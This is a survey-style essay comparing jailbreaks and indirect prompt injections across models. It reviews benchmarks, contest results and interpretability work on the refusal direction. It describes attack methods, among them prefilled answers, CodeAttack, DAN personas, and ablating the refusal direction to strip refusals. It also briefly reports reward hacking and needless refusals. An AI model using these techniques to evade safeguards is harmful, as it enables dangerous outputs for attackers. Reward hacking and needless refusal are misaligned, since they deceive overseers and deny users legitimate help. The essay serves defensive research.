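*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an attacker, using text that contained three harmless leftovers, such as an editor's note or a formatting hint. A model passed if it did the user's task and ignored all three. The pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 37.6% for the largest, with 235 billion. No safety rule was at stake, so a failure of safety training can't explain the decline.

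To find out why, Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They divided the perplexity of an answer that obeyed the leftovers by that of a correct answer. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter model, which therefore predicted the wrong answers almost as well as the right ones. However, the wrong answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, and bigger models in the same family may predict its writing better for unrelated reasons.

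Across different developers, the relation between capability and vulnerability mostly disappears. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science, was -0.31 and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones were safer. Nguyen and colleagues also found only a weak negative correlation between vulnerability and general ability (-0.28), and GPT-5 was more vulnerable than both the smaller GPT-5-Nano and the newer GPT-5.4.

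The BIPIA result therefore isn't a general rule. Greater ability can make a model more responsive to embedded instructions, but how the developer trains it seems to matter more.

### Does the training cover too few kinds of text?

Mismatched generalization applies to injections more easily than competing objectives does. A model can follow an instruction in almost any language, file format or tool result, but the examples that taught it to treat embedded instructions as data may cover far fewer. This explanation assumes the model was trained on such examples. Most of the models tested in BIPIA probably weren't, in which case they had no such training to generalize.

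The BIPIA fine-tuning results are mixed on this point. Nearly all the test attacks failed even though they were of different types from the training attacks, so the training did generalize within the same five tasks. In one version, though, the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B fell below 1% on every text task but rose from 16% to 22% on code. Code supplied only about 1% of the training prompts, and this thin coverage may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because the rate on code fell to about 1% when Yi and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the training targets instead of the model's own.

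Training on one format can also help with others. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples in which the instruction and the text arrived in one message. The pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% in that format, from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt, and by about three points when it came in a later message. Scores on general instruction-following tests did not fall. This is some evidence against the competing-objectives explanation, because it shows that a model can learn to ignore embedded instructions without getting worse at following its user's instructions.

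Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They studied direct prompt injection in a setup where the system prompt contains a task and the model should treat the user message purely as data. After fine-tuning on about 2,300 harmless examples, Llama 3 8B resisted many more attacks. But when they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user message, the model's answers hardly changed, because it had learned to obey certain kinds of task wherever they appeared.

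Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem, but Wang and colleagues then found that the model also gave special weight to whatever came nearest the beginning of the input. On one test, putting a few general sentences before the main instruction cut the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%. More training data helped here too, but the researchers expect such repairs to keep exposing new shortcuts.

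The model learned a different rule from the intended one that happened to fit the examples it saw, so "too few formats" is slightly misleading. More examples will help only if the two rules give different results on them. Narrow training can also make a model too cautious. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) warns that models trained against injections may cut short harmless reasoning on topics missing from that training.

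There is less evidence on tools. In the competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% against agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the lower rate is what mismatched generalization would predict, but the settings also differed in what the attacker had to achieve. None of these experiments isolates the effect of language.

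### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

Poor generalization may not fully explain even jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from three families and sampled ten answers to each. They scored each answer for harmful help, then defined a jailbreak's strength as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest.

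They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. Each model processed the same 10,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers linked each prompt to the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If G₁ and G₂ are the two models' sets of links, then:

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

The similarity of two models is the number of links they share, divided by the number that appear in either. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. For less similar models, the prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor.

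To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three models to each imitate a model from another family, using only that model's answers to harmless prompts. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. They conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent their inputs, and "not merely" because safety training fails to generalize.

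The experiment gives good evidence that representations matter, but weaker evidence against mismatched generalization, since a model's representations presumably shape how its training generalizes. If two models represent a role-play request similarly, their refusal training will probably generalize to it in both or in neither, so the flaw in representation could be how generalization fails.

Angell and colleagues tested no injections, but the competition provides a partial comparison. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. This looks a little like the effect of jailbreak strength. However, the researchers did not measure how similar the models' representations were, and any collection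 of attacks that vary in difficulty should show the same pattern.

### Are the explanations specific enough?

Stated loosely, the two explanations would fit almost any failure. Whenever a model does the wrong thing, one can say that another goal took priority or that its training didn't cover the case. One example is a harmful request posed as an educational question. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as competing objectives, because the model puts helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. One could just as well call it mismatched generalization, because the refusal training didn't cover requests in that form.

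Researchers still treat the explanations as hypotheses. The same paper says that the reasons safeguards fail are still not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries to test mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually. If the combined attacks succeeded, that would not confirm the explanation, because combining attacks can also put more pressure on the model to comply.

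The explanations do say something when a researcher names the goals or the gap in advance. Wei and colleagues did this with another attack, which forbade the usual phrases of a refusal. It worked on 25% of requests to GPT-4, and reversing the rules cut that to zero, as competing objectives predicts. Applying the explanations to injections means naming different things:

| | Jailbreak | Injection with a harmless request |
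|---|---|---|
| Goals in conflict | Following instructions or continuing text, against refusing harmful requests | Following any instruction, against following the user's |
| What the training missed | Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms | Embedded instructions in unfamiliar forms or places |

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections can both result from mismatched generalization, but what fails to generalize is different in each case. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in Korean should help against Korean jailbreaks, but it gives the model no obvious reason to ignore a harmless instruction on a Korean web page.

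Competing objectives is a better candidate for a shared cause, because instruction following appears in both columns of the table. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model with different amounts of general instruction-following training, while keeping the examples of refusal and of ignoring embedded text fixed. If more of this training made both jailbreaks and harmless injections succeed more often, that would be evidence of a shared cause. None of the experiments described here did this. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that even training models of several sizes on one recipe was too expensive, so it compared Meta's existing models.

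## Do models that resist one attack also resist the other?

If jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections exploit the same weakness, models that resist one should usually resist the other. Comparing existing models is a rough way to test this, and it takes much less work than training new ones. However, researchers measure the two kinds of resistance with tests that have little in common.

### What the standard tests count

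HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, is a standard test for jailbreaks. It lists 510 harmful behaviors, and researchers run an attack for each one. A second language model, fine-tuned for the task, classifies each answer by whether it shows the behavior. The attack success rate is the share of behaviors that this classifier detects.

StrongREJECT, a 2024 test by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, has 313 forbidden questions and also grades how useful the answers are. A judge model decides whether the target refused (r is 1 if it did and 0 if not), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is:

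score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, an answer rated 3 for both specificity and convincingness scores 0.5, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. Souly and colleagues added these ratings because earlier judges gave too much credit to jailbreaks that produced vague or useless text. Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

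InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether agents resist indirect injections. Qiusi Zhan and colleagues published InjecAgent in 2024. In each of its 1,054 cases, a simulated tool result contains an attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker wants. For an attack that steals data, the agent must make two calls, one to fetch the data and another to send it out.

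AgentDojo pairs users' tasks with attackers' tasks in over 900 combinations and counts only actions that actually happened in its simulated environment. Hofer and colleagues note that it also runs each attacker's task alone, as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the model can do it. This control is useful because it can reveal tasks that the model would refuse no matter who asked.

A 30% success rate on HarmBench means the attack got forbidden text for 30% of the behaviors, while on AgentDojo it means the agent carried out the attacker's task in 30% of the combinations. These rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack the model resists better. A low rate may also just reflect a weak search method. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG, an automated method that does well on jailbreak tests, and it hijacked Qwen3-4B in only 24.1% of attempts. They blame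 the method's instability on a limited computing budget.

### One model, many scores

The success rate of one type of attack on one model also varies widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never worked in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts without additional safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

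One can't convert a single-attempt rate into a rate for many attempts by arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance of success on each would make at least one success 86% likely after ten attempts and almost certain after 200. The measured rate after 200 was only 78.6%, so the attempts weren't independent. Presumably attacks succeeded often in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

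OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains three very different results for indirect injections against the same underlying model:

- In OpenAI's own automated test, 0.21% of attacks succeeded.
- In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate was 8.5% when the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario.
- OpenAI sent 16,600 malicious emails to "dots", its always-on agents that run on Astra, and none succeeded.

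OpenAI also ran 100 attack chains against dots, each repeatedly revising one email in response to what the agent did. None of the 2,638 attempts worked, but zero successes in 100 chains is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per chain.

Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, also make comparisons harder. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one model under different safeguard settings. With the outside biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening, a check meant to catch dangerous biological orders. With the production safeguards on, every variant refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. These tests used harmful requests and didn't test disguises, but outside safeguards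 make jailbreak scores hard to compare for the same reason.

It probably also explains an odd pair of results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. The safety research group FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. Yet when OpenAI turned off its production safeguards and ran a different set of jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of those seeking high-risk biological help.

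### What OpenAI means by "direct"

Some published comparisons of "direct" and "indirect" attacks can be mistaken for comparisons of jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. A reader could easily take the first figure for jailbreak resistance, which it doesn't measure.

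The 99.99% figure measures resistance to direct prompt injection. In a direct attack, as OpenAI defines it, a user tries to override higher-priority system or developer instructions. OpenAI calls these attacks "instruction hierarchy" violations. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), the October report that Cross discusses, has separate sections for jailbreaks and prompt injection. In OpenAI's September jailbreak test, GPT-6 Sol refused between 79.8% and 90.5% of prompts, depending on the topic, which is far below 99.99%.

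The 97.13% figure may also be unreliable. Cross took it from CellCog, a blog that had analyzed OpenAI's system card, along with a figure of 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an indirect attack success rate of 2.94% for the older GPT-5.6 Luna, so it resisted about 97.06%. The new Luna would then be slightly worse than the old one, although OpenAI said in September that it had improved substantially. OpenAI may have changed the test or the model by October, or the blog may have misread something.

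### Paired scores for OpenAI's models

OpenAI's static jailbreak test is a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran them with production safeguards off. The table shows results for two of the test's five categories beside those from OpenAI's automated test of indirect injection. Both tests score single attempts, but OpenAI doesn't say whether outside safeguards were on during the injection test. The injection figures for GPT-6 Sol and Luna are the ones Cross reports.

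| Model | High-risk biology jailbreaks refused | Cyber jailbreaks refused | Indirect injections resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 59.0% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 91.5% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 79.8% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 87.5% | 95.80% |

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted nearly all the injections and hardly any of the biology jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence for two separate failures than it looks, because the model was at a disadvantage in the jailbreak test and had an advantage in the injection test. Attackers had designed the jailbreak prompts to beat older models, so OpenAI expected those models to score low. The injection test used attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which had also generated prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training.

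Resistance to both attacks improved with GPT-6 Astra. The share of injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an 18-fold drop, while the share of high-risk biology jailbreaks that the model failed to refuse fell from 94.2% to 2.7%, a 35-fold drop. On Gray Swan's 1,810 curated injections, the success rate within 15 attempts also fell, from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI ran this test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the safeguards may account for some of the improvement.

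Astra's improvement in jailbreak resistance seems to extend beyond prompts it memorized. Half of the static prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and Astra also did better than earlier models against other attackers that changed tactics over several turns. However, OpenAI changed Astra's pre-training data and its grading during reinforcement learning, added new training against jailbreaks, and continued training on injections. The jailbreak and injection scores could have risen together for unrelated reasons.

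The four models rank in a fairly similar order on both attacks, but four is too few to support a strong conclusion. The order from most to least resistant to biology jailbreaks is Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two swap places for injections, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 means identical orders. Random orders of four models would agree at least this closely one time in six. The correlation drops to 0.4 when cyber jailbreaks replace biology jailbreaks, because GPT-6 Luna is more resistant to them than GPT-6 Sol.

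Luna's jailbreak scores may also make it look more robust than it is. OpenAI warns that some of them may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A model that refuses more often can do well on jailbreak tests without being any better at recognizing a disguised harmful request.

In the next generation of models, jailbreak resistance may have declined without a similar decline in injection resistance. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's summary of its tests, which found regressions in jailbreak resistance. In response, OpenAI adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests. On most alignment tests, particularly agentic ones, the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of resistance can change separately, because those tests cover much more than injections.

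### Claude and Gemini

Claude Fable 5 appears to be strong against both attacks. Its safeguards held against FAR.AI's jailbreaks. On injections, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, "and by extension Fable 5", did about as well as earlier models overall, but that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites results from Anthropic's system card for coding tasks with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, where the attack success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8.

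Anthropic's safeguards make these results hard to pair. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak score for Fable therefore partly measures those safeguards, while an injection with an innocuous goal, such as adding an extra link, may never trigger them.

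Reco, a security vendor, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on content policy bypass, which is close to jailbreaking, and on prompt injection. Their overall safety scores were nearly identical, but Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong and declined, while Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus. Fable 5 returned nothing, with no explanation or tool call, in 52% of the content policy bypass tests and 52% of the prompt injection tests.

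This match is very close, but it is weak evidence that jailbreaks and injections exploit the same flaw. A filter that blocks anything suspicious would produce the same pattern even if the model behind it handled the two attacks in unrelated ways. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 5 is weak for a similar reason. Anthropic says that it resisted prompt injections better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but also refused more legitimate ones. The malicious requests may also have been plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

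The available jailbreak and injection results for Gemini 4 come from different models in the family. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt on Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of getting help with a chemical weapon and a 6.2% chance with a biological one, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On indirect injections, PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If Neon resists injections as well as Carbon does, Google's models would rank higher on injections than on jailbreaks, but the evidence for this is weak because PromptArmor is advertising its own benchmark.

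### Contests open to the public

Public red-teaming contests, in which people compete to break models, avoid some of these problems because every model faces the same participants under the same rules. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues described covered only indirect injections. Gray Swan runs contests that collect both jailbreaks and injections, and it doesn't tell participants which models they are attacking. It relaunched its contest for AI agents in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

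In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These headline figures give each of the 24 models a single rate, so they can't show whether the models that resist jailbreaks also resist injections. That would require ranking the models separately for each attack.

Even if models ranked the same on both attacks, that would not necessarily mean the attacks exploit the same failure, because a developer that works hard on safety will probably do better on many unrelated tests. Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task with no attacker involved. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. This is the same order as for jailbreaks, though three models are too few to prove much.

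### Why the rankings could agree or disagree

General safety effort could produce a sizeable correlation even if the two attacks exploited entirely separate weaknesses. Suppose that a model's resistance to jailbreaks (J) and to injections (I) each depends on its developer's overall safety effort (E) plus training specific to that attack (a or b):

J = E + a

I = E + b

If E, a and b vary independently and by equal amounts across models, the correlation between J and I is 0.5. The correlation is higher if developers differ more in overall effort than in what they train against. General ability could play the same role as E, since a stronger model may be better at recognizing a disguised request and at working out who wrote an email. The evidence for this is thin, because Dziemian and colleagues found no significant relation between ability and resistance to injections across developers.

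The choice of injections matters too. OpenAI describes Gray Swan's scenarios as attempts to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system, or move money without authorization. Refusal training alone might block some of these attempts, so it could raise both the jailbreak and injection scores.

If the rankings disagreed, differences in training would be an obvious explanation. A developer whose customers mainly want email and coding agents might train mostly against injections, while one worried about biological weapons might focus on jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's injections, and its successor then received new training against jailbreaks. Two models could start with the same weakness, yet one could end up better at resisting injections and the other at resisting jailbreaks, because their developers trained them against different attacks.

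A better comparison would test a few dozen models on jailbreaks and harmless injections, with the same number of attempts and no outside safeguards, and adjust for how often each model refuses legitimate requests. A strong correlation in that test would rule out several mundane explanations, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a shared weakness or general safety effort. Distinguishing those requires changing something in one model and checking whether its response to both attacks changes.

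## How does refusal work inside a model, and does it bear on injections?

Researchers can change how a model responds to an attack by editing its internal state while it runs. The best-known edit turns refusal of harmful requests off or on. If the same edit also changed how often a model followed instructions planted in emails and web pages, that would be strong evidence that jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections exploit the same weakness.

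### The refusal direction

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand long, and each layer of the network adjusts those numbers by adding to them. The list at a given layer is called an activation. We can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular way for all the numbers to change together.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal. They used a method called difference-in-means:

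1. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's message.
2. They averaged the activations on the harmful instructions (μ_harmful), did the same for the harmless ones (μ_harmless), and subtracted:

   r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

3. They repeated this for every layer and every template token, then kept the r that was best at both preventing and causing refusals on a separate set of instructions.

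To make the model refuse, they added r to each activation x at the layer where they had found it:

x′ = x + r

To stop the model refusing, they removed the part of x that points along r, at every layer and every token. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, then r̂ · x measures how far x extends in that direction, and the edit is:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r, the difference between the averages, is (4, 0). Adding r to a harmless activation of (1, 1) gives (5, 1), the harmful average. Removing the component along r from a harmful activation of (5, 1) gives (0, 1), so the number that separated the two groups is now zero.

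Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the refusal direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

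The method also works on at least one model that reasons before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the direction from Qwen3-14B, which raised its compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding the direction cut its compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

These edits require access to the model's internals, so they aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense of an input a user types, but they show what a jailbreak has to overcome.

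Arditi and colleagues also edited some models' weights so that the models could no longer produce the direction. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. This bears on whether trained refusal works like an instruction from a higher authority. If written safety rules and trained refusal relied entirely on the same direction, removing it should have disabled both, but the written rules apparently still gave Llama 2 some protection. The evidence is limited because the system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen 7B, and further analysis suggested that the prompt's content didn't fully explain the gap in Llama 2.

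### More than one direction

Later work has found that more than one direction can control refusal. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found "cones" containing infinitely many such directions, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages.

Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests too vague to answer, and of requests for things the model can't do. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

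Adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse more requests of every kind, and the directions differed mainly in how the models worded their refusals. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, models refused few harmful requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Removal is therefore a better test than addition of whether two behaviors share a mechanism.

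In reasoning models, refusal also depends on the text the model writes before its answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a small DeepSeek reasoning model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. It complied with 39% when they kept its original reasoning, 70% when they removed the reasoning, and 94% when they let it write new reasoning under the same steering. When they gave that new reasoning to the unsteered model, it complied with 48%. An experiment that edits activations but keeps the old reasoning could therefore miss much of the edit's effect.

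### Recognizing harm without refusing

The difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests could represent either that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent these separately. Subtracting the activations at the last token of the user's instruction gives a harmfulness direction, while the same subtraction at the template tokens just after it gives a refusal direction.

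When Zhao, Huang and colleagues steered models along the harmfulness direction, the models treated harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make the models refuse without changing whether they classed the request as harmful. A model can therefore refuse a request it internally classes as harmless, which may explain some needless refusals.

A jailbreak can succeed because the model doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but answers anyway. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found examples of both in Llama-3.1-8B by measuring how far each successful jailbreak prompt moved the model's activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions.

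CodeAttack, which hides a harmful request in a programming task, is an example of an attack whose harm the model doesn't detect. Its prompts scored low on both directions, close to ordinary harmless prompts. The harm became partly visible once the model was writing its answer, but by then the model was already complying. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, suspect that a similar delay can occur within the network, when a disguised request's harmful meaning emerges only after the layer where refusal is easiest to control.

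DAN, a jailbreak that gives the model an unrestricted persona, had the opposite pattern, with prompts that scored high on harmfulness but low on refusal. A third attack, PAIR, uses another model to keep rewriting the request. Its successful prompts scored low on harmfulness but high on refusal, so a high refusal score doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) gives more exact figures for a model that complies with requests it represents as harmful. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without the attack and only 3% with it. Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to score how strongly the model represented a request as harmful. The average score was 0.975 for requests the model complied with under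 attack, 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without the attack, and 0.055 for harmless ones.

The harm score is high under attack partly because Kwon measured it at the end of the user's prompt, before the attacker's words, where the attack couldn't have changed it. The result still shows that recognizing harm isn't enough to make a model refuse. When Kwon weakened the attack so that the model refused 41 of 70 requests, the harm score modestly predicted which ones it refused. Recognizing harm apparently still made refusal more likely, but the full attack overrode that effect.

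Kwon also tested a base model, which had no safety training. Blocking its attention to the supplied opening cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking a similar amount of attention elsewhere had no effect. Much of the attack's effect therefore seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. CodeAttack looks more like mismatched generalization, since the model could interpret the hidden request but didn't classify it as harmful.

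### Would the refusal direction detect an injection?

The way researchers compute the refusal direction suggests that it won't detect an injection whose request is harmless. They subtract the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. All of these prompts are user messages, so information about the source of the text should be roughly the same in both averages and cancel out. The resulting direction mostly reflects whether the request is harmful.

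A request to add a link to a summary would probably score about equally low on the refusal direction whether it came from a web page or the user, but the model should follow it only if it came from the user. *Readable Before Actionable* likewise treats injection as a question of a command's authority within the task rather than its harmfulness.

This argument isn't conclusive, because training may have linked the two. If developers trained a model to resist injections using mostly harmful examples, the model might have learned to treat any instruction in a web page as a sign of harm. Even a harmless injection would then score high on the refusal direction.

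The closest evidence on requests that are forbidden but harmless comes from questions about a model's system prompt. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared how Gemma-2-9B refuses these questions with how it refuses harmful requests. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap.

Khindkar and Povarova then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many more specific features, and switched off 250 features at a time:

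| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | System prompt questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250 linked to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| 250 linked to system prompt questions | 95% | 35% |

This suggests that a model can lose much of its resistance to harmful requests without becoming more willing to reveal its system prompt. However, each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, and Gemma mostly replaced formal refusals with vaguer evasions instead of answering the questions. The separation was also less clean at a later layer, where switching off the harm features made Gemma somewhat more compliant with system prompt questions too. These questions resemble direct prompt injections because they come from a user and seek something the developer may want withheld, so the results are weaker evidence about instructions from a third party.

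Some evidence also points to a possible shared mechanism. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be compliant with its activations under the opposite instructions. Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-8B cut its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Then removing the direction at a late layer brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The compliant direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so adding it didn't simply cancel the refusal direction.

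A model pushed toward general compliance might obey a stranger's email as readily as it obeys a user's harmful request. If so, jailbreaks and injections could share a mechanism that depends little on detecting harm. But Zhong and Li tested only harmful requests from users. Their edit also did more than make Llama compliant, since 56% of the edited model's responses were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

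### Refusal as a second barrier

Refusal could still stop harmful injections, even if the refusal direction can't be used to detect harmless ones. If an email tells an assistant to send phishing messages and the assistant mistakes this for its user's request, it may still refuse because phishing is harmful. Refusal would then be a backup to the rule that emails have no authority.

Rahman and Kim's experiment on indirect injection offers a hint of this, since open requests for a secret failed even without a rule against leaking it. The model may have ignored those requests because they looked harmful, or only because they looked out of place in a web page.

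The reason an injection failed is often hard to determine. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku explicitly declined a planted instruction to escalate permissions. In other cases, an agent may ignore an injection only because the injection is unrelated to its task. The paper's measure of resistance counts both as successes, so it can't show how much refusal training contributed.

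The second barrier is probably weakest in agents, where injections are most dangerous. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the models could carry them out with tools. All the requests came from the user and none was disguised, so the experiment tested plain refusal rather than jailbreaks or injections.

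Every model refused less often when it had tools and an instruction to use them. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% with tools. Much of the drop occurred even when the models were shown the relevant tools but told to reply in plain English.

The models still represented harmfulness when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from ordinary conversations and used it to score requests in the tool setting. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. But a request had to score much higher than in conversation before the models would refuse it. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with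 tools than in conversation. An injection that asks an agent to forward a file or pay an invoice would probably score even lower, so refusal would offer little protection against it.

Refusal with tools was also easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak search on requests that each model refused both with tools and in conversation. Within 40 steps, the search broke Qwen3-32B's refusals 92% of the time with tools and 8% of the time in conversation. A weaker version of the edit that removes the refusal direction was also enough to break refusals with tools, though the researchers treat that result as only suggestive.

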